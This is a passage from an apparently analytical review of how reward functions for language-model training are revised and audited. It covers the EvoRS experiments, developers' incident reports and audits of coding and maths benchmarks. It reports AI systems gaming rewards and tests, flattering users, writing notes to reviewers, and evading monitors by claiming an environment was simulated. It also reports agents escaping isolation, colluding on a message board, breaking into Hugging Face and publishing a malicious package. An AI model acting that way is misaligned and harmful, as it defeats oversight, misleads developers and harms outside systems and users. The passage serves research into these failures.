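Li and colleagues trained the same starting model with five kinds of reward. Three other language models, GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, then judged the results without knowing which method had produced them. The last two columns give the rate of known shortcuts, such as invented statistics in writing or dramatic padding in roleplay. The roleplay rate is per conversation turn.

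| Reward used in training | Writing quality | Roleplay quality | Writing shortcuts | Roleplay shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| One fixed rubric for all prompts | 56.3 | 59.9 | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| A fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 60.0 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| Growing rubrics, as in *DR Tulu* | 56.2 | 59.6 | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| New rubrics for each pair of answers | 56.4 | 58.6 | 10.1% | 8.8% |
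| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% | 5.3% |

EvoRS improved roleplay substantially and was the only method that improved on the starting model. In 145 of 194 conversations, the judges scored it above the method that used a fixed rubric for each prompt. It also produced fewer repeated sentences, a measure that doesn't depend on any judge's taste. Repeats made up 1.1% of sentences with EvoRS, compared with 7.0% for the starting model and 15.8% with a fixed rubric for each prompt.

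The improvement in writing is small. EvoRS beat the fixed per-prompt rubric on 502 prompts, lost on 463 and tied on 29. One of the three judges, GPT-5.6-Terra, gave EvoRS 50.0, only slightly above the starting model's 49.8.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

| Version of EvoRS | Writing quality | Roleplay quality |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.0 | 65.7 |
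| Without the option to reject all candidates | 56.8 | 63.9 |
| Without comparing candidates | 57.0 | 62.5 |
| Without a record of earlier reviews | 56.9 | 62.4 |
| Revising criteria only | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Final reward used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

The last row is the most direct test of whether revision helps, because it uses EvoRS's final reward from the start of training. This lowered scores by 0.7 points in writing and 5.1 in roleplay compared with revising the reward during training. Even though the final reward contained all the repairs, it was hardly better than the single fixed rubric that EvoRS had started from.

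This resembles the failures that McKinney and colleagues found when they reused learned rewards. Perhaps the final criteria separated a trained policy's answers well but gave little guidance to an untrained one. The final reward still had some value, judging by the shortcut rates. In writing, training on it from the start produced shortcuts in 5.4% of answers, compared with 6.5% for the full method. In roleplay, the rate was 7.2%, compared with 5.3% for the full method. A good fixed reward may therefore be enough to suppress known faults in some tasks without being the best guide to quality.

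Li and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their general conclusion that a comprehensive reward written in advance cannot replace one that changes with the policy. They estimated uncertainty by resampling the test items, which doesn't show how much the results would vary across repeated training runs. The policies had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, and the larger one gained 1.8 points over its starting model in roleplay, compared with 4.8 for the smaller one. The experiments covered two kinds of text and no tasks that required tools, and other models did nearly all the grading.

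### Does a moving reward destabilise training?

Revising a reward can make a policy worse even when the revision uses better data. One method in the reward-repair experiments, modelled on that of Christiano and colleagues, learned the whole reward from comparisons. In the tomato grid, its true performance rose and fell as comparisons accumulated. After 1,800 comparisons, in many of which the judge preferred the robot that visited more tomatoes, the method had learned to reward every step onto a tomato square, so the robot stayed on one tomato.

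A researcher can use the true reward to keep the policy from a good round and discard the next, but a developer without access to it may not know which round was good. The repair method's rule of leaving the reward unchanged where it already agrees with the judge reduced this problem. Replacing that rule with the standard way of learning from comparisons made performance much less stable and lower on average.

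The training algorithm can also limit how often developers revise a reward. Most of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments use an algorithm with a second network that predicts future reward. The researchers reset this network after each revision, and its predictions were then poor for about 20,000 samples. Retraining the reward model every 100,000 samples gave a better final result than retraining it more often, and retraining every 10,000 samples was significantly worse.

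EvoRS could change its reward after only 640 answers. It used group-relative training, which needs no prediction network, and it made small edits to an existing reward instead of training a new one. Either difference might explain why frequent revision worked there, but no experiment has separated their effects.

### Comparing scores from different versions

After a revision, the same score can mean something different. Suppose a writing model's average reward is 0.70, and a new check halves the score of 30% of its answers. If those answers previously scored the same as the rest, the average falls to 0.595 although the model hasn't changed. A developer looking only at the training curve might think the model had got worse. Making the grader more lenient could similarly hide a real decline.

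Revising the reward makes scores from different weeks hard to compare. This is less of a problem for group-relative training, which only compares answers scored with the same version of the reward, than for the people supervising it. To follow progress, developers can score a saved set of answers with both the old and the new reward, as EvoRS does when it replays recent cases. They also need an outside test that stays the same throughout training.

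Li and colleagues fixed their lists of shortcuts before comparing the methods and hid them from the designer, so EvoRS couldn't simply learn to pass that test. But they drew up the lists from the starting model's answers, so the lists might omit shortcuts that only a trained policy would discover, and the lower shortcut rates don't measure those. A fixed test makes scores comparable, but its coverage can become outdated, just as a reward's can.

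### Shared blind spots and a drifting reviser

Replaying answers won't reveal mistakes that the grading model and the policy share. In the main EvoRS experiments, the policy and the grader came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the designer and one of the final judges came from OpenAI. EvoRS also ranked first with the two judges from other companies, so favouritism within one family can't explain its whole lead. Errors common to all the models could still affect the result.

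Li and colleagues compared some of the models' judgements with people's. Two of the auditing models agreed with human labels for shortcuts on 90% and 88% of 60 answers. Agreement was lower when people ranked answers by quality. The models' combined ranking matched the human one on 71% of pairs in 20 groups of answers, whereas the models agreed with one another on 84% of pairs in the full set of 480 groups. The human samples are small, but they suggest that models are better at spotting a named fault than at judging which answer is better. Agreement between several models is therefore weaker evidence of quality than it may appear.

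An automatic reviser can also move the reward away from its original purpose through a series of small changes. EvoRS compares each candidate with the current reward, and a candidate can pass even if it lowers a reliability measure by just under 0.05. After ten such changes, the measure could be almost 0.5 lower than at the start. The designer has instructions to preserve the main objective, but instructions are a weaker safeguard than a test. Developers could add a test that compares every candidate with the original reward on a set of answers that people have judged. They could also require a person to approve large changes, as some do before putting a training environment into use.

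Replay catches some of the reviser's mistakes. At step 90 of the writing run, the designer tried a different scoring method for its check on placeholders and similar faults. Replaying the new method on real answers showed that it gave a perfect score whenever the grader returned an empty list of flaws, so adopting it would have disabled the check.

### Fixed intervals or revision triggered by evidence

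A developer can review the reward on a schedule or wait for signs of trouble. Scheduled reviews are simple and can find faults that nobody thought to monitor for. But a fault that appears just after one review will affect training until the next, and a reviewer who is expected to show results may change a reward that was working.

Waiting for evidence avoids unnecessary reviews only if the evidence is reliable. A falling reward is a poor trigger for a review, because the reward often rises while a policy is exploiting it. Better signs include more groups with identical scores, more repeated text, or a growing gap between the reward and a trusted evaluation. In the experiment on predicting the outcomes of research proposals, that gap widened sharply after step 64. A trigger based on the gap could have caught this, but the developers would have needed to keep collecting real outcomes to measure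 it.

EvoRS combines the two approaches by reviewing the reward every five steps and changing it only if a candidate passes the replay. Li and colleagues chose the fixed interval for simplicity and to control costs, and they leave reviews triggered by accumulated evidence to future work. No experiment described here directly compares the two kinds of schedule.

Reviewing less often would save little computing time in this case. Each review took about 243 seconds, which adds 49 seconds, or 6%, to an average training step of 802 seconds. Halving the number of reviews would save about 3%. The case for waiting is stronger when each revision needs new human judgements, or when the algorithm needs time to recover, as it did in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments. Developers could then still run quick automatic checks often and revise the reward only when the checks find a problem.

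## Developers' reports on re-examining their own rewards

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of rewards that went wrong while they were training models for release. These accounts cover conditions that experiments rarely reproduce, such as training in many environments at once and using one model's answers as training data for the next. But a company that finds a fault usually fixes it without training a second model to see what would have happened otherwise, so it can seldom prove what caused the problem or how well the fix worked.

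### User ratings and the sycophantic GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its follow-up account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

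Adding a new reward can change which answer scores higher even if nobody alters the old one. Suppose the old reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a new reward based on user ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the new reward makes up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Checking each reward separately would not reveal the change, so a reviewer has to compare answers using the combined score.

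The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting answers that pleased users too much. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the measurements looked good. It later said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

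### A reward for a nerdy style

ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI trained using a reward meant to encourage a playful, enthusiastic style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this reward led several generations of models to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The rise didn't seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI connected it to the Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4 used such words even more.

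The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin" in them. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. However, its instructions asked for playful language, so they could have produced some of this even if the reward had no fault.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words. This percentage doesn't measure how large the difference in scores was or how often the words appeared.

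OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had instructions for the Nerdy personality, but creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred. Training on the model's own answers could then reinforce the habit, and OpenAI found many creature words in the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5. A reviewer who looked only at conversations with the Nerdy personality would have missed this spread.

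OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

Comparing answers to the same task provides good evidence that the reward favoured creature words. The evidence that it caused their spread is weaker, because something else in training could have raised their use both with and without the Nerdy instructions. Training a model without the reward would test this, but OpenAI doesn't report having done so. The fault was also unusually easy to trace because it appeared in specific words, such as "goblin", that could be counted. A reward that taught the model to play down bad news would have been harder to trace, because OpenAI would have had no single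 word to search for.

### Graders that could read the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of misconduct. If the reasoning affects the reward, however, a model may learn to leave those signs out while still misbehaving. OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading chains of thought.

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated system found breaches of the company's policy against grading chains of thought in training that had already finished. The breaches affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. OpenAI had not written any criteria for grading the reasoning, but some graders received it with the attempt they were scoring. A review of a reward therefore has to check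 the grader's input as well as its instructions.

OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, though it could not rule out effects that are difficult to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined an early draft and mostly agreed in its published assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and results on a test of how well the reasoning could be monitored stayed fairly steady throughout the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on that test.

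Redwood Research was more concerned about rare effects that these checks would miss. The graders with access to the reasoning scored 1.5% of the attempts used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a harmful goal in one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader lowered the score only then, the model could learn to keep the goal but stop mentioning it. The average scores would hardly change. Commercial training is so extensive that even a tiny fraction of it might exceed the amount used in most research on how quickly reasoning becomes unreliable.

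Redwood's reviewer guessed there was about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed mentions of harmful goals or other worrying thoughts. OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the reviewer would otherwise have had about deploying the models. But the reviewer said the evidence would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of selective reporting, since some of the company's assurances depend on information it did not share.

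OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication, so the outside review improved the report. Redwood also notes that Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the models' reasoning to graders in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Both companies were trying to avoid this, so a policy alone was not enough to prevent it.

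### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic discovered its mistake while its wider system for checking environments was under strain. Of these developers' reports, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how such a system grew and where it failed. Anthropic began building monitoring tools at the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it did not detect the model's tendency to reward hack until late in training. The tools grew from a few classifiers (models that label behaviour) into an automated review of every environment before and during training.

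In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. The instructions in some environments mentioned a reviewer, but the model had started writing these notes even in tasks that didn't mention one. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version of the model saved before it learned these habits, and changed the environments before continuing.

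Correcting a reward stops it from reinforcing a habit further but does not necessarily remove the habit. Going back to an earlier version of the model removes it, but also discards everything useful the model has learned since. This is practical only if the developer notices the problem early. OpenAI's creature words had appeared several models earlier, so going back to a version without them would have meant discarding far more work. Anthropic does not report how often Mythos Preview showed either habit after training resumed, so readers can't tell from its account how well the changes to the environments worked.

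By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could vet them. Its automated system flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag. The backlog in such a process can grow quickly. For example, if a team adds 200 environments a week, the system flags 10% of them, and reviewers can judge 15, the backlog grows by five a week. If production doubles, it grows by 25 a week.

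In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software, which had also caused the accidental training on reasoning, and required rewards and environments to follow an agreed specification. Each environment's owners tested and repaired it during the freeze. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, and every repaired environment had to be recertified before being used in another training run.

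During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only once they were fixed. The faults included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. The figure doesn't show how much of the training used those environments or how much harm they did. It also doesn't show how many rewards had gone out of date, because it counts tasks that were impossible from the start along with tasks that a stronger model had learned to exploit.

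Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. The automated system also missed some flawed environments. For example, if the system flagged 80 of 100 flawed environments and reviewers wrongly dismissed 10% of those flags, 28 flawed environments would remain. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more accurate.

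Another pause followed in the summer, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It stopped using higher-risk environments to train unreleased models for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor training for behaviour such as attempts to escape. It already had a classifier for evaluations, but modified the training version to avoid encouraging the model to evade it. If being caught lowers the reward, for example, training makes attempts that avoid detection more common. By the end of August, most training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier.

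### Tracing an incident back to training

Anthropic suspected that flawed environments had contributed to the unauthorised access. Its experiment with 80 hackable environments, described earlier, showed only that this was plausible.

In a later assessment of four incidents, Anthropic examined the transcripts and the training more directly. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model ignored or misread evidence that it was connected to the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task. For example, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

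Anthropic searched its models and training data as far back as the Claude 4 series for the origin of the biased reasoning, but could not find a single root cause. Some reinforcement learning attempts showed similar reasoning, but it did not become more common during training, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its environments did not directly encourage it. Adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

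These results weaken the case that rewards made the models' reasoning biased, but they don't settle whether flawed environments made the models reckless. A model could learn to pursue a score regardless of the consequences without its reasoning becoming more biased. The test conditions also mattered, because a configuration error had left the internet connection open even though the instructions stated that the models had no access.

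The investigation also showed how easily a review can miss incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to read the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious. In a separate test, a monitor that reads the models' reasoning failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation. A policy that argues that its shortcut is legitimate could mislead a model reviewing rewards in the same way.

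Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with the option to extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with it. This should let METR examine explanations that Anthropic's own investigators did not consider.

### Honest failure and detected cheating

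OpenAI's most serious incident happened in July 2026 during an evaluation on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task required AI agents to exploit a specified software weakness and retrieve a secret. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, shared information on an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

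The computer scientist Brad Knox, who also took part in the survey of trial-and-error reward design described earlier, analysed the scoring with two coauthors. *AI agents are going rogue* (Shao and Nolan, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, reports their argument that an agent that could not solve a task had nothing to lose by cheating, because it got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught. Knox said this was probably one of several reasons for the agents' behaviour.

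Suppose the same scoring is used to train a coding assistant, which makes eight attempts at a bug that can't be fixed. In six it stops and reports the problem. In the other two it cheats, and the grader catches it once. The undetected cheat scores 1 and the detected one scores 0. The table gives the advantages under GRPO, the group-relative method described earlier, for three different rewards for stopping honestly.

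| Reward for stopping | Undetected cheat | Detected cheat | Each honest stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.32 | −2.46 | 0.19 |

With no reward for stopping, training discourages stopping honestly as much as it discourages detected cheating, and strongly encourages the undetected cheat. With a reward of 0.5, the effects on the two cheats cancel out. With a reward of 0.7, training discourages cheating overall and encourages stopping honestly. In general, to discourage cheating overall, the reward for stopping has to exceed the chance that a cheat succeeds, unless detected cheating scores below zero.

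If a high reward for stopping applied to every task, an assistant that could fix a bug half the time would score more by giving up (0.7) than by trying (0.5 on average). The grader therefore has to distinguish broken tasks from working ones. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely when necessary.

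The July scoring could not have taught the agents to cheat in this way, because it was part of an evaluation and did not update the models. It could affect them only if they already cared about their scores, and many clearly did. They had read the public version of ExploitGym's grader, which checks that an agent found the flag by exploiting the intended weakness. Most had already obtained the correct flag by cheating but believed it would not be enough, so they kept attacking Hugging Face.

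OpenAI's version of the grader did not check which method an agent had used, so the agents' extra work did not improve their scores. This also complicates Knox's analysis, which fits the scoring the agents expected better than the scoring OpenAI used. If a stolen flag was enough to pass, the real grader favoured cheating over an honest admission even more strongly.

OpenAI also looked for the origin of the behaviour in training. In one case, an agent told to recreate a software package exploited a weakness in the testing interface, copied the original package and received a high reward. OpenAI re-examined a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found that complex cheating of this general kind had become more common, and that training had then reinforced it. The company says only that this may have contributed to the incident.

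The setting also seems to have mattered. The evaluation did not use the instructions and safeguards that OpenAI gives its public models. In later tests, using ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A flawed reward may therefore have given the models a tendency that appeared much more often in some settings than in others.

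The independent report by METR (2026) and Redwood Research describes agents working together on general-purpose cheats, such as replacing the target software with a dummy. EHO Musings, a personal newsletter, reports that METR judged at least 30% of the exploits to be impossible using the required weakness. If that figure covers the same 898 tasks, only 22% of which had never been solved, OpenAI's models must have obtained some correct flags without using that weakness. That would be a further sign that a correct flag was poor evidence of the intended skill.

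### Checks at other developers

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a coding model looked for these faults during training. They ran each proposed fix in a separate environment so that the model could not carry over changes that affected the grader, and they removed later changes from the projects' history. When a fix passed the tests, another model checked the fix and the tests for signs of reward hacking, and any successful hack it found earned a reward of zero.

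This penalty helps when some other attempts solve the task honestly, because the hack then scores below them. It has less effect on a task nobody can solve. If honest failures also earn zero, the detected hack scores the same as they do, which is the problem Knox identified.

When every attempt at a task failed, the developers had a model investigate whether the task was difficult, unclear or broken, or whether the grader was at fault. Another model checked whether successful solutions had exploited gaps in the tests, and whether hidden tests required something the task had not mentioned. The developers also looked for identical or very similar fixes that had received different grades, which can reveal an unreliable grader even when no one knows the correct answer. The report suggests that these checks are practical, but doesn't show how many faults they missed or how much they improved the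 model.

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models by reinforcement learning in many fields, argues that developers should also study how reward hacks emerge during training. It created tasks in which a model had to follow instructions but could also earn reward by using hidden keywords. It believes reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on how carefully the reward is written. If so, inspecting the reward alone will not reveal whether a particular model will discover a flaw.

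### Reports without a comparison group

User complaints exposed the sycophancy and drew attention to the creature words, strange notes revealed the problem in Mythos Preview, and a dedicated scan found the graders that could read reasoning. None of these developers reports that a falling training score revealed the fault. In several cases, the developer found the cause only after the fault had affected more than one model. Developers therefore have good reason to check for problems the reward can't measure before they reuse a model's answers or environments.

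It isn't possible to tell from these accounts how common such faults are, because companies choose which problems to publish. They are more likely to describe a problem that has already caused public trouble or has a satisfying explanation, and they rarely publish reviews that found nothing or repairs that made a model worse. According to the Romanian outlet Financiarul, Steven Adler, who formerly worked on safety at OpenAI, told *Fortune* that the growth of reinforcement learning had made it harder to check every training scenario for unintended solutions. Even the companies are therefore probably unaware of some faults.

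Outside reviewers can correct some of this bias, but they still depend on the developer for access. OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, according to Redwood Research, and removed some quantitative details from the published report. The investigators had far too much material to read by hand, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

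The most serious weakness for anyone deciding whether to review rewards more often is the lack of a comparison group. Anthropic suspects that its work on environments prevented more severe incidents, which is plausible. But the April freeze changed the software, specifications, review process and environments together, and Anthropic trained no equivalent model under the old arrangements. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the two companies' models took the top seven places in Gray Swan's outside tests, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim. However, developers differ in far more than how they review rewards, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of those reviews. A better test would be to train one small model on the environments from before a review and another on the repaired versions.

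## Audits of tests and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a grader, which developers across the industry use to compare models. Like other performance measures, it can become worse at distinguishing good performance from bad over time, as the performance paradox predicts. Many coding benchmarks grade with the same kind of hidden unit tests that developers use as rewards. Developers rarely publish their rewards, but anyone can examine a public benchmark, so benchmark audits provide some of the best evidence of how often such tests are wrong.

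### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model the report and the unrepaired code, and the model's fix must pass hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 that seemed sound, which became SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

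The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one specific solution. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task never mentions that name, so a working fix fails if it calls the function anything else. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

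The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those 82 and the other 418 were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only slightly above the record.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been nearly impossible. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the task did not explicitly require but that a later version of the software had introduced. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so it had probably seen those tasks in training. These examples don't show how much memorization raises scores. But a model that can reproduce the original fix can also supply the unstated names that faulty tests require, so such tests can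 reward memorization over skill.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath

SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, 731 of them public. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited these tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number of broken tasks at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

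Models could pass some of the broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would get 70% from those, so at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests too weak to reject an incomplete fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied solutions from the projects' histories, so Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark.

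The grader for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, compares a model's answer with a stored one instead of running unit tests, and the stored answer can be wrong. In May 2026 its publisher, Epoch AI, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

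### Why faults matter more near the top

Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have tests that reject correct solutions. Models A and C have seen the original solutions and pass 30 of the faulty items by reproducing unstated details. Models B and D pass none.

| Model | Sound items passed, out of 900 | Faulty items passed, out of 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (early) | 180 | 30 | 21.0% |
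| B (early) | 270 | 0 | 27.0% |
| C (recent) | 864 | 30 | 89.4% |
| D (recent) | 882 | 0 | 88.2% |

A and C, the weaker systems in their pairs, each gain three points from memory. B still outscores A because it leads by nine points on the sound items, but D leads C by only 1.8 points on those items and so scores lower.

The faulty items also make up a growing share of the failures. B fails 730 items, of which 14% are faulty. D fails 118, of which 85% are faulty, so a developer who studied D's failures to find its weaknesses would mostly find errors in the benchmark.

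Faulty items change the ranking only if they affect models differently. If C had also failed every faulty item, it would have scored 86.4% and stayed behind D. FrontierMath seems closer to this case, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores for all models but left the rankings similar. Epoch keeps nearly all the problems private, so models have less chance to memorise a wrong answer.

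In SWE-bench Verified, too, faults are concentrated among unsolved tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to judge whether a task's tests would reject some reasonable correct fixes, and flagged the task if both judged that they would. On tasks whose quality was already known, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. Across SWE-bench Verified, it flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 systems solved and 5% of those that at least 90% of them solved.

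Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 fixes that had failed. With the looser tests, 61% passed, which would raise each of the top 30 scores by 6.6 to 12 points. Some of those fixes may still be wrong, because when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes also passed.

A benchmark score can be too high to be a measure of skill. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, checked a benchmark for sorting scanned documents into types and found that about 10.5% of its labels were wrong. If the test portion has the same error rate, a model that was always right would score about 89.5%. The best reported score is 98.8%, which would require matching most of the wrong labels. A model could have learned these from the training portion, which contains near-duplicates of 35.2%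 of the test documents. Researchers have reported improvements as small as 0.19 points on this benchmark.

### Tests that accept wrong solutions

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified started from tasks that o3 often failed, so it was poorly suited to finding undeserved passes. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for them among 11,041 passing fixes from the top 30 systems. They first used a language model to write tests for code that the fixes affected but the benchmark's original tests never ran. The model then wrote plausible but incorrect fixes and, whenever one passed the tests, added a new test to reject it.

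One task concerned how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so they passed 25 fixes that did not convert the password to text. Across the benchmark, the stronger tests rejected 2,184 fixes, or 19.78%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

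Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand and found that those for 53 tasks rejected valid alternatives. They corrected these tests before calculating the results. Excluding those 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%.

Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites studies in which 12.75% of one system's fixes, and an average of 7.8% of the passing fixes from three systems, were wrong but accepted. The method in *UTBoost* (2025), which also adds tests written by a language model, rejected only 105 of the 11,041 fixes. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly an auditor checks the fixes.

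An audit's result depends partly on what the auditor counts as wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 cases in which a training reward had accepted a program that extra tests rejected. Its initial criteria classed 68.84% of the programs as truly wrong, but the corrected criteria classed only 47.57% that way. In many of the other cases, the extra tests were at fault.

On SWE-bench Verified, overly strict tests lower scores by about as much as weak tests raise them. Loosening the strict tests adds up to 12 points, and strengthening the weak ones removes 14.56 points on average. A total score could therefore look about right even if many individual solutions were graded incorrectly.

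### The same faults in training

SWE-Gym is a collection of training tasks built much like SWE-bench, with hidden tests that determine the reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited it with two families of language models and counted a suspected fault only if running the code confirmed it. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that their 9-billion-parameter model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

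Developers often drop tasks that the model never solves, because it learns nothing from them. This removes the worst set of tasks but keeps the faulty ones that influence training. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved supplied a fifth of the groups it could learn from.

They then trained the same model on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. It scored 2.4 points higher on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than when trained on the original sample. Dropping just the never-solved tasks brought no such gain. Adding tests made no detectable difference, though the new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes that had passed.

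The developers' own reports lack this kind of comparison, but the gains it shows are modest. The faults existed before training began, so the result is stronger evidence for auditing a reward at the start than for auditing it repeatedly.

### Three scores for one model

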